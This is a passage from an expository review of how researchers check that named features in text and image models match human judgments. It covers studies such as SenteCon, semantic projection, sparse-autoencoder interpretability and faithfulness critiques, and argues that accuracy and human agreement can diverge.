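Conclusions in psychology and health research are often about the construct a feature is named after. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* identified more than 5,000 studies across 13 social-science disciplines that cite important work on text analysis. Measuring psychological constructs was consistently a main use among the most cited of these studies in each discipline. Suppose such a study reports that a therapy reduces anger in patients' messages. If the anger score actually tracks exclamation marks, the study has found a change in punctuation, and its conclusion may be false even though every calculation is correct.

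Pita reports a case where coding errors could have produced a false finding. Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes that trained sociologists had developed. The best model reached an average F1 of 0.41 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1). For ten of the codes, the errors were related to who was speaking. On low educational ambition, the errors were 48 percent more negative for refugees than for hosts, and 49 percent more positive for parents of sons than for parents of daughters. Errors of this size could reverse the sign of a relationship. A model trained on the sociologists' codes had biased errors for only one of the 19, so the task's difficulty does not explain the result.

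Human codes exposed the problem here, which supports collecting them, but a high overall correlation with them would not have ruled it out. Suppose people's average anger rating is 1.0 for group A and 0.8 for group B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. A model matches every rating in group B but scores everyone in group A 0.3 too low. Its averages are 0.7 and 0.8, so a study based on its scores would conclude that group B is angrier. If the groups are the same size, the correlation between the scores and the ratings is still 0.96. Anyone who plans to compare groups should therefore also check whether the errors differ between them.

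A feature's name also matters when people want to correct a model. A doctor who uses a concept bottleneck model may see that it has wrongly detected bone spurs in an X-ray, change that concept to "absent" and get a new prediction. This works only if the feature named "bone spurs" tracks what the doctor means by bone spurs. In the earlier example, a linear layer gave "This is totally your fault!" a sum of 2.03 for negative sentiment, with a weight of 5 on an anger score of 0.41. A reader who knows that the speaker is joking might lower the anger score to 0.10, which brings the sum down to 0.48. But if the feature tracks exclamation marks, the weight of 5 was right for exclamation marks, and the reader has replaced a score for them with a judgment about anger, so the new prediction could be worse.

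A high correlation is also not enough for people to correct a graded feature safely, because they must know its scale as well as its meaning. The human raters gave this line 1.83 for anger on their scale from 0 to 2. Someone who entered that number would raise the sum from 2.03 to 9.13, even though the human rating and the model's value indicate the same level of anger. Yes/no concepts such as "bone spurs" largely avoid this problem.

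### Comparing embedding axes with human judgments

A feature's name can be wrong even when a developer chose sensible words to define the feature, so the name needs to be checked against human ratings. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested features defined this way. They used GloVe word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. To build an axis for size, they took the embeddings of "large", "big" and "huge" and those of "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine pairwise differences between the two groups. If *a* is the resulting vector and *x* is the embedding of a word such as "horse", the horse's size score is its position along the axis, (*x* · *a*) / ‖*a*‖, where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*.

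The researchers tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger, clothing by cost or first names by gender. Most categories had 50 words. For each combination, 25 people rated the words, and the researchers correlated the average ratings with the words' scores. This is equivalent to a correlation across texts, but with single words instead. In an earlier version of the study, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) explain that raters placed each word on a sliding scale from 0 to 100, with the same words at its ends that defined the axis. The ratings and the axis were therefore based on the same definition of the feature. The researchers dropped four other combinations, including clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed with one another.

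The median correlation was 0.47, or 0.52 after adjustment for the reliability of the ratings. Individual results ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. The median reliability was 0.94, and reliability was only modestly related to how well the scores matched the ratings, so disagreement among the raters does not explain most of the failures. These results are good evidence for checking each feature against people, because all the axes were built the same way and had equally plausible names, yet some matched human judgment closely and others not at all. The same axis can also match human judgment in only some categories.

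The study also shows how much it matters how a feature is built. When each feature used only one end of its axis, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. An example with invented numbers suggests why. Let "big" be (4, 1) and "small" be (4, −1), where the first coordinate is something the two words share and the second is size. Let "horse" be (1, 0.5) and "mouse" be (3, −0.8). The dot product with "big" is 4.5 for the horse and 11.2 for the mouse, so the mouse appears bigger. Subtracting "small" from "big" removes the shared part and leaves (0, 2). The dot products are then 1.0 and −1.6, so the horse appears bigger. SenteCon's features also have no opposite end to subtract, because they measure only closeness to a topic's words. However, its encoder and sentences differ too much from this setup to assume that its correlation would be similarly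 low.

Whole texts are harder to score than single words. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) applied the method to 247 observations from 145 people, who described whether they had felt depressed or worried over the previous two weeks. One depression axis ran between sets of single words such as "happy" and "sad". Another used full sentences from the CES-D, a depression questionnaire. The participants also filled in symptom questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, which measures depression too but supplied none of the sentences. The table gives the correlations between the axis scores and the PHQ-9, corrected for the PHQ-9's measurement error.

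| Form of the answer | Axis from single words | Axis from CES-D sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Words selected from a list | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Words the person wrote | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Short phrases | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Free text, scored as a whole | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Free text, average over sentences | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Every row uses the same axis from single words, under the same name, but the axis works well for selected words and hardly at all for a whole paragraph. A researcher who had validated it on word lists and then applied it to diaries would have had little reason to trust the results. The axis does poorly on paragraphs partly because its scores for free text are unreliable. When Luongo and colleagues split each text into two halves and scored them separately, the estimated reliability was only 0.21. Researchers therefore need to test agreement on the kind of text they will apply the feature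 to. The comparison here is with the writers' self-reports, so it concerns their depression and not how depressed their texts sound to others.

Pellert and colleagues tested the relations between features, which is a less direct approach. They embedded the 57 items of a questionnaire about personal values, such as the importance of having a good time, and grouped them into its 19 dimensions. For each of the 171 pairs of dimensions, they compared the similarity of the embeddings with the correlation between the two dimensions in people's answers, pooled from 49 countries. The two measures correlated at 0.74. This shows that the embeddings capture much of how human values relate to each other, but it is weak evidence that a single feature has the right name. In the theory behind the questionnaire, the values form a circle with similar ones next to each other. If they were evenly spaced and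 similarity depended only on distance around the circle, moving every name one place along would leave all 171 similarities unchanged, a mistake that ratings of individual items would reveal.

### Features that restate the label

A feature can agree almost perfectly with people and still explain little. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether a text is about sports, with a feature named "mention of sports terminology". It would be easy for coders to apply this definition and for a model to match their answers. But someone who asks why an article was labeled "sports" learns only that it contains sports terms. The difficult part of the decision is now determining the feature's value, which the explanation doesn't cover. A feature such as "contains a final game score" is more informative because it points to specific evidence that a reader can look for.

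Wang and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that a feature must be distinct from the label, and later turn both conditions into a formal criterion. Distinctness has to be a matter of degree, since features that help predict a label usually correlate with it. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a feature merely restates the label. In a collection of arguments, for example, nearly every negative line might be angry, but "anger" would still mean something different from "negative sentiment", because a sad line can be negative without being angry.

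Whether a feature meets the condition also depends on the task. "Mention of sports terminology" explains almost nothing about why a text counts as sports, but it could usefully explain why an article attracted many readers. Its agreement with human coders would be the same in both cases.

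## The view that agreement is the wrong test, or only part of one

Even researchers who rely on agreement accept that a feature can match human ratings but explain little, as "mention of sports terminology" does for a sports classifier. Critics object more fundamentally that a feature that matches human ratings may have no influence on the prediction. They also argue that the test may exclude features that people could learn but have no word for, and that it ignores how much effort readers need to understand an explanation.

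### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning that the model never used.

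Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model. Explanations that help their users can also be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users who trust the better-looking highlights will make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

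The objection applies to named features too. Suppose an anger feature matches human ratings perfectly, but the linear layer gives it a weight of zero. A reader who sees a high anger score next to the label "negative" will probably assume, wrongly, that the score contributed to the label. Inspecting the weights would reveal this mistake, but measuring agreement would not, because agreement doesn't depend on them. For more complicated models, researchers use erasure, which means removing the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as important and checking whether the prediction changes.

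Agreement is also an average over many texts, while an explanation usually concerns one prediction. A feature that correlates at 0.95 with the ratings may still give scores of 0.40 and 0.50 to two lines that people find equally angry. If the feature has a weight of 5, this difference changes the model's weighted sum by 0.5, which can be enough to change the predicted label. If such differences carry information about the label, they are a form of leakage.

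The reply is that a misnamed feature can't give the reader a faithful account of the model either. If an "anger" feature tracks exclamation marks, as in the earlier example, a reader who knows exactly how much it contributes to the sum will still have a false belief about the model.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the parts of a model do the tasks they are named for, such as "find" and "filter". To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against an image, the model should find the dogs, filter for the black ones, count both groups and compare the counts. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each part should have selected. The most accurate model judged 71.2 percent of the sentences correctly, but its parts matched the experts' boxes with an F1 of only 0.11, out of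 an achievable 0.89. In one version, "find" selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Using a simpler counting part, training first on labeled objects and giving parts less access to the rest of the sentence raised the F1 to 0.47, with an accuracy of 68.7 percent. Subramanian and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it is a test of agreement because it compares the model's parts with human annotations.

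A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), examines models that highlight some words of a text and then predict the label from those words alone. The highlights are faithful by construction, since the predicting stage receives nothing else. But the highlighting stage could determine the label itself and encode it in the highlights, for instance by marking the beginning of the text for one label and the end for another. For one such method, a classifier given only the positions of the highlights recovered the model's decision on film reviews 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model may not use such a code, but its design doesn't prevent one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask that, besides being faithful, an explanation present the parts of a model in a way that leads people to expect what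 those parts actually do, and for a named feature that expectation comes mainly from the name.

They still reject plausibility as a goal, because users want to understand a decision, even a wrong one, and don't want to be persuaded that it is right. But rating a text is different from judging an explanation, since a person can rate a line for anger without seeing the model's prediction. The ratings test a factual claim about the feature's values, which may turn out to be false. The objection does hold against anyone who treats agreement as evidence of what a prediction depends on. To understand that, a reader needs to know which numbers affect the prediction and what those numbers measure, and human ratings help only with the second.

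### Concepts that people have no word for

Raters can only apply a name they already understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words are not enough, because models' concepts differ from people's. They discuss the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a neural network whose activation correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of sentences. Its name encourages people to assume that it measures what they mean by sentiment. A new word for the model's version would remind them that it probably differs in systematic ways that nobody has yet described.

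Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in ordinary words may be enough, but they compare using one to giving up the word "house" and explaining the idea every time. People also combine short words into new ones, such as "houseboat", which they can't easily do with a paragraph.

Chess provides some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its internal activations that correspond to plans, and kept those that contained information absent from human games and that another AI system could learn. Four grandmasters solved puzzles illustrating these concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. Several of the plans, such as advancing a pawn in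 front of one's own king to gain space, go against what chess players learn.

The players' scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each round and the fourth had 16, so they solved only five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. All four had the same training, so it is impossible to tell how much practice alone would have helped, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The training apparently failed to teach one concept, which involves playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster solved a puzzle on it before the training and missed one afterwards.

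Schut and colleagues tested whether people who have seen examples can predict what the system will do in a new case. Their test still compares a system's output with human judgment, but the people learn the concept from examples instead of a word. The argument extends the agreement test more than it refutes it. It also leaves the original test in place for a feature with an ordinary name, such as "anger".

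### Predicting where a feature fires

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares image models by how well people can predict a feature's value from examples. In earlier experiments, participants saw images with high and low values of a feature and chose which of two new images would also have a high value. Participants can often answer by elimination. When Colin and colleagues replaced the high-value examples with almost uninformative images from the middle of the range, participants should have been right 50 percent of the time. They were right 60.0 percent of the time for one model and 53.6 percent for another. An earlier study had scored the same two models at 83 and 80 percent, but the second model comes out ahead once these baselines are subtracted.

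The new experiments avoid this by having participants produce an answer themselves. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 559 images, the researchers took the three features that mattered most to the model's classification, which gave 1,677 trials per model. Participants saw a synthetic image that maximizes the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it is active.

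In the localizability task, they then click on the place in a new image where they expect the feature to fire. Let *p* be the percentile of the clicked pixel's heatmap value among all pixels of that image, written as a fraction, and let *m* be the percentile of the average heatmap value. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *m*, if *p* < *m*

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), otherwise.

If the average value is at the 70th percentile, a click on a pixel at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and a click on one at the 35th scores 0.25. A pixel with the average value always scores 0.5, so 0.5 counts as chance for every feature, whether it fires in one spot or over most of the image.

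The other task tests nameability, which Colin and colleagues call semanticity. Participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP measures how well the description fits image crops around the places where the feature activates most strongly; the chance level is 0.19. A sentence encoder measures the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. About 440 people took part in the two experiments, and the 377 who passed the quality checks gave about 13,400 responses.

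Two of the six models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models, trained on large collections for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The table combines the main scores with figures from Colin, Oliver and Serre's shorter report on the same models, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*. ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs in a standard collection that a model classifies correctly. Alignment is how often a model makes the same choice as people when comparing three images.

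| Model | Localizability (%) | Fit of descriptions | Similarity of descriptions | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Fine-grained alignment (%) | Coarse-grained alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
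| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |

All four foundation models score below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability and on both measures of nameability. Participants' confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68, even though DINOv2 has the lowest localizability and the least similar descriptions. The localizability scores depend on how the researchers make the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second to fourth.

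### What six models can show

Localizability's correlations with ImageNet accuracy (−0.48) and fine-grained alignment (−0.41) are not statistically significant, but its correlation with coarse-grained alignment (0.84) is (*p* = 0.036). Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's performance is a poor indicator of whether people can interpret its features.

Six models are too few to establish that. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval around −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a severe trade-off, no relation or a moderate positive one. The interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.10 to 0.98. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of models limits statistical power and makes it hard to separate properties that vary together.

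The choice of coefficient also matters. The longer paper describes its figures as Spearman's rank correlations, but the scores in the table give those figures only with Pearson's formula. Spearman's formula gives about −0.75 for accuracy and 0.77 for coarse-grained alignment. These correlations are about equally strong, and neither is significant. The study is good evidence that accurate models can have features that people find hard to interpret, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off.

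The closest relation was with locality, the degree to which a feature fires in a small part of the image. Locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, perhaps because a feature spread over a whole scene gives people no obvious place to click. But it also correlated at 0.99 with how well descriptions fit, a measure that involves no clicking.

### Fine and coarse alignment

In a companion study, *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had aligned by fine-tuning it on human similarity judgments. They used the clicking task and analyzed responses from 119 participants.

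| Model | Localizability (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Fine-grained alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 84.0 | 86.8 |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| DINOv2, aligned | 86.8 | 77.0 | 95.5 |

The aligned model was significantly more interpretable than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other, but it lost 7 percentage points of accuracy. The aligned model and the original DINOv2 share an architecture and their original training, so comparing them isolates the effect of the fine-tuning better than comparing six unrelated models does, though they are only one pair.

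The result seems to conflict with the six-model study, because the similarity judgments used for fine-tuning come from NIGHTS, the same collection that supplied the fine-grained scores with no clear relation to localizability. Fine-grained judgments concern small differences, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, while coarse-grained judgments concern broad categories. Given a buffalo, a spider and some grass, for example, most people would presumably pick the grass as the odd one out. A model can match people on butterflies and still group the spider with the grass, perhaps because both consist of thin lines. Its features may then combine things that people would not group together, which makes the features hard to recognize in a new image.

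Part of the conflict may come from the narrow range of the fine-grained scores. All six models score between 83.5 and 87.8 percent, and such small differences may poorly predict the effect of raising a model's score to 95.5 percent. Fine-tuning can also change several properties at once. The aligned model's features were visibly more local, and locality was the best predictor of interpretability among the six models. Its coarse-grained alignment may have risen too, since a model that learns to ignore distortions and fine texture could give more weight to the kind of object in the image. This is a conjecture, because Colin and colleagues measured the aligned model only on NIGHTS and not on the coarse-grained judgments that would test it.

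### Dimensions that look human

A feature can seem easy to name and still differ from the human concept. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared how people and an image classifier, VGG-16, pick the odd one out among three images. The human data were 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 objects. For the network, they treated the two images with the most similar activations as the pair and the third as the odd one out, for 20 million triplets. From each set of choices, they derived a short list of dimensions that predicts those choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

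Many of the network's dimensions looked interpretable. Twelve people viewed images from the upper part of each dimension's range and gave labels such as "food-related" or "round". Heatmaps highlighted sensible regions, images generated to maximize a dimension matched its label, and changing an object's color or shape mostly had the expected effect.

The direct comparison with people was less favorable. The best-matching pairs of human and network dimensions correlated at up to about 0.80, and the rest matched progressively less well. The similarities between objects, calculated from all the dimensions, correlated at 0.55 between people and the network. The network's "animal" dimension was low for some images of animals and high for cages and mesh. Its "string" dimension included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved. When two raters classified the dimensions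 by type, most human dimensions concerned meaning, while the network's relied more on visual appearance.

These results show a gap in tests based on a feature's strongest examples. If most of the top images show animals, people will call the dimension "animal", even if images of cages appear farther down the list. The nameability task of Colin and colleagues has the same weakness, because it compares each description only with places where the feature fires most strongly. Their clicking task uses new images, but the feature is important in all of them, so participants never have to predict whether it fires, only where. Ratings of a broad sample of items, including those with low scores, would reveal the cages, which favors ordinary agreement as a test whenever a feature has a name that people can rate.

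### The effort of reading an explanation

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* treats interpretability as low cognitive load, meaning that a reader needs little effort to see why two question-based embeddings are similar. The load is the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts, because the reader has to go through these questions to understand the similarity.

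The method lowers this number by replacing specific questions with more general ones. In one example, two texts about blood pressure both get a "yes" on whether they explain a concept or process and on whether they suit academic use. One question about enhancing understanding or skills replaces those two. Two questions about health and clinical or educational context become one about physical or anatomical concepts. The load for these questions falls from four to two.

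Performance generally improves with more questions. On a test of how well similarities between embeddings match human judgments of sentence similarity, the average rank correlation was 0.743 with 861 questions, 0.788 with 3,462 and 0.793 with 13,914. Going from 3,462 questions to 13,914 roughly quadruples the list but raises the correlation by only 0.005, so a reader may reasonably prefer the list of 3,462.

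This trade-off differs from a loss of agreement, because a longer list can be tiring to read even if every answer is correct. A short list can still be wrong, since a model that answered "yes" to a single question at random would have a load of at most one. Replacing specific questions with general ones can also introduce errors. For example, a text about health need not discuss anatomy. The automatic check of whether a specific question implies its general replacement gave a probability above 50 percent for only somewhat more than two thirds of questions at many pairs of levels. The count also treats all questions as equally hard to read, and the paper calls for a fuller human evaluation of their quality and interpretability. Cognitive load is useful for choosing between sets of features whose answers people have already checked.

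## The SenteCon study: higher accuracy with lower agreement

SenteCon, the source of the *Friends* ratings, is also the main evidence that training a text model for accuracy can lower its agreement with people. Lin and Morency, who published the study in July 2023, wanted features with the readable names of LIWC and the accuracy of an encoder. One version of their method matched the encoder's accuracy, and another agreed with human raters better than LIWC did. On the one dataset where they measured both accuracy and agreement, no version did both.

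### From a word list to a score

SenteCon needs a lexicon and an encoder. It first runs every word that the lexicon lists under a topic through the encoder, and averages the resulting embeddings into a single vector, the topic's centroid. To score a new sentence, it runs the sentence through the same encoder and compares the embedding with each centroid. If a topic has *m* words with embeddings *e*₁, …, *eₘ*, and *u* is the embedding of the sentence, then

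*c* = (*e*₁ + … + *eₘ*) / *m*

score = (*u* · *c*) / (‖*u*‖ × ‖*c*‖).

The second formula is cosine similarity. It depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In an invented example with embeddings of two numbers each, the family words are "mother" (4, 0) and "cousin" (2, 2), and the money words are "cash" (0, 2) and "salary" (2, 4). The centroids are (3, 1) for family and (1, 3) for money. A sentence with the embedding (2, 0) scores 6/6.32, or 0.95, for family and 2/6.32, or 0.32, for money. It can get these scores even if it contains none of the four words, in which case a word count would give it zero for both topics.

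Lin and Morency justify using single words on the grounds that a word's embedding reflects the many sentences containing that word in the encoder's pre-training data, so the average over a topic's words roughly summarizes all those sentences. Adding a topic requires only a new list of words, not labels or further training.

A second version, SenteCon+, adapts the centroids to one kind of text using a reference corpus of unlabeled sentences from the same source as the texts to be scored. When one of these sentences contains a word from a topic's list, SenteCon+ includes the embedding of the whole sentence in the average that forms that topic's centroid. For example, if the lexicon lists "fault" under negative emotion, "This is totally your fault!" counts toward the centroid for negative emotion.

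SenteCon+ uses the lexicon to choose its sentences, so it inherits some of the errors of word counting, such as ignoring the negation in "It's not your fault". Lin and Morency reply that sentences without negation far outnumber those with it, so the average stays close to the intended meaning. They recommend plain SenteCon if the reference corpus is very small and the task depends heavily on constructions such as negation. Word counting has problems besides negation, since LIWC's emotion words did not contribute to the emotion in about 30 percent of the Facebook posts described earlier.

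In a test with the small encoder MiniLM, a reference corpus improved SenteCon's accuracy only when it came from the same source as the text being classified. SenteCon predicted the sentiment of MELD lines with 56.4 percent accuracy without a reference corpus and 61.3 percent with a corpus of other MELD lines. The other corpora lowered accuracy below 56.4 percent, to 55.7 with medical abstracts, 53.9 with summaries of newspaper articles and 55.6 with telephone conversations, even though the conversations are also dialogue.

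### The human ratings

To find out which features people would agree with, Lin and Morency dropped LIWC's 33 grammatical categories, such as pronouns and articles, and kept the other 52 as topics. They drew 100 lines at random from MELD and recruited raters through Prolific, a platform for online studies. They split the topics into five sets, four of 11 and one of 8, and showed each rater one line at a time with one of the sets. Six people rated each line for each topic, giving 100 × 52 × 6 = 31,200 ratings. All the raters were fluent in English and passed an attention check.

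The raters had much less guidance than a codebook would give. The instructions explained the scale and said that a line might express none of the topics. For some topics, raters could see a longer description by moving the cursor over the name. Lin and Morency call the average reliability of 0.686 moderate to good, but in the guideline they cite, "good" begins at 0.75, just above the top of their confidence interval.

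Several of the 52 topics are not subjects but ways of talking, such as filler words, hesitations like "umm", swearing and online slang. A word count may do about as well as an encoder on these, since they largely consist of particular words. Each of these topics has the same weight in the correlation across topics as family or death.

The study compared six methods with the ratings. One was the ordinary LIWC word count. Another was an earlier extension of LIWC that also counts words whose word2vec embeddings, which ignore context, are close enough to that of a listed word. The other four were SenteCon and SenteCon+, each with the pre-trained MPNet encoder and with one fine-tuned on MELD.

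In the fine-tuned versions, the changed encoder embeds both the new sentence and the words or sentences used to compute each centroid. The names and word lists stay the same, but every number computed from them can change.

### Agreement before and after fine-tuning

SenteCon and SenteCon+ both agreed with the raters much better than the two lexicon methods did when they used the pre-trained encoder, and much less well when they used the fine-tuned encoder. The differences were significant in paired *t*-tests for both encoders. SenteCon and SenteCon+ did not differ significantly from each other when they used the same encoder, nor did the two lexicon methods.

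Lin and Morency show the averages over all 100 lines in a bar chart and list the separate correlations for ten randomly selected lines. The table gives these correlations to two decimals and omits the word2vec method, which averages 0.21.

| Line (some shortened) | LIWC word count | SenteCon, pre-trained | SenteCon+, pre-trained | SenteCon, fine-tuned | SenteCon+, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
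| "What?" | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| "Really?" | 0.21 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| "It's really sweet…" | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| "Tell her to wear her own earrings." | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| "This is totally your fault!" | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| "My first time with Carol was…" | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| "No! … You can have this back…" | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
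| "Yeah, and to save you…" | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| "Hey. Call me…" | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
| "What?! I didn't touch a guitar!" | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Ten lines can only illustrate the result, but their means follow the same order as those in the full study. Fine-tuning lowers the correlation on nine of the ten lines for both SenteCon and SenteCon+. The exceptions are "What?" and "Really?", which contain almost no information for raters or models to use. A paired test on the ten lines gives a *t* of 2.5 for SenteCon and 4.8 for SenteCon+, both above the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

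The comparison with the word count is much closer. Fine-tuned SenteCon falls below it on six of the ten lines and fine-tuned SenteCon+ on eight, but neither difference is significant (*t* = 1.1 and 2.2). The ten lines are enough to show that fine-tuning lowers agreement, but the finding that agreement falls below that of a simple word count depends on the full set of 100.

In the fine-tuned columns, Lin and Morency give the same pair of values, 0.260 and 0.003, for the line about something sweet and the line about earrings. This is more likely a copying error than a coincidence, because the other four methods have different values for the two lines. If one of the rows is wrong, correcting it would be unlikely to bring the fine-tuned means up to the mean for the word count. The true values would have to be about 0.80 and 0.81, and no correlation in the table is higher than 0.67.

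Even the best version has a mean of only 0.36 on these lines, well below the rough ceiling of 0.83, which is the more cautious of the two estimates discussed earlier. The scores for a single line will therefore often rank topics in an order that people would not choose.

### Why the pre-trained version beats counting

Lin and Morency attribute SenteCon's advantage over lexicons to its use of context. The word2vec method recognizes many more words than LIWC but ignores the sentence around them, and it did not agree with people significantly better than LIWC. To test whether SenteCon uses context, they collected sentences containing words with two meanings, such as "bright", which can mean shining or intelligent. They then compared SenteCon's scores for the word as used in each sentence with its scores for three synonyms of each meaning.

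For all five words tested, the scores were closer to those of the right meaning. The similarity for "bright" was 0.692 with the right meaning and 0.608 with the wrong one, and for "cool" (calm or impressive) it was 0.419 and 0.292. These results confirm that context moves the scores in the right direction. They don't measure how much of the better agreement with human raters comes from context, because nobody rated these sentences on the topics.

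Other evidence suggests that recognizing more words can also matter a great deal. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (Deng and Li, 2026) scored posts from a Chinese fitness app in two ways, using the same lists of opposed words. One method counted the listed words in each post. The other averaged the embeddings of all the words in a post and measured where the average fell on an axis between the two lists, much as the earlier study of size and danger did for single words. Three experts had coded the posts by hand.

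| What the score measures | Posts | Posts with a listed word | Rank correlation, counting | Rank correlation, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic or exhausted state | 536 | 9.7% | 0.161 | 0.850 |
| How specific a goal is | 518 | 32.4% | 0.733 | 0.895 |

These embeddings give each word the same vector in every sentence, so context in Lin and Morency's sense can't explain the difference. Counting does badly on physical states because it finds a listed word in only 52 of the 536 posts. Deng and Li report the correlation of 0.161 as significant at the 0.001 level. That would be impossible with 52 posts, so the calculation evidently treats the other 484 as tied at zero.

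Unlike the SenteCon study, Deng and Li's study calculates correlations across texts, and its posts all contain the kind of statement the experts were coding. Together, the two studies make it fairly safe to conclude that embeddings can match human ratings better than word counts can, in both kinds of correlation. Deng and Li did not fine-tune an encoder on labels, so their study provides no evidence about the second half of the SenteCon result.

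### What fine-tuning gained

To measure task accuracy, Lin and Morency trained a linear layer on top of each set of features, using MELD and three other datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews and IMDb contains complete reviews, both labeled positive or negative. MOSI contains opinion videos from YouTube, scored numerically for sentiment. The table gives accuracy in percent for every dataset except MOSI, for which it gives *R*², the share of the variation in the sentiment score that the predictions account for.

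| Features | MELD emotion | MELD sentiment | SST | IMDb | MOSI (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest label, or the mean) | 48.1 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| LIWC word count | 46.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 0.20 |
| SenteCon, pre-trained | 47.7 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 0.51 |
| SenteCon+, pre-trained | 54.6 | 61.6 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 0.49 |
| MPNet embedding, pre-trained | 58.9 | 65.0 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.48 |
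| SenteCon, fine-tuned | 57.2 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 0.67 |
| SenteCon+, fine-tuned | 59.9 | 68.1 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 0.67 |
| MPNet embedding, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning raises the accuracy of SenteCon+ from 61.6 to 68.1 percent on MELD sentiment, from 88.0 to 93.2 on SST and from 86.3 to 95.0 on IMDb. The error rate on IMDb therefore falls from 13.7 to 5.0 percent. These gains are large enough that a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose to fine-tune.

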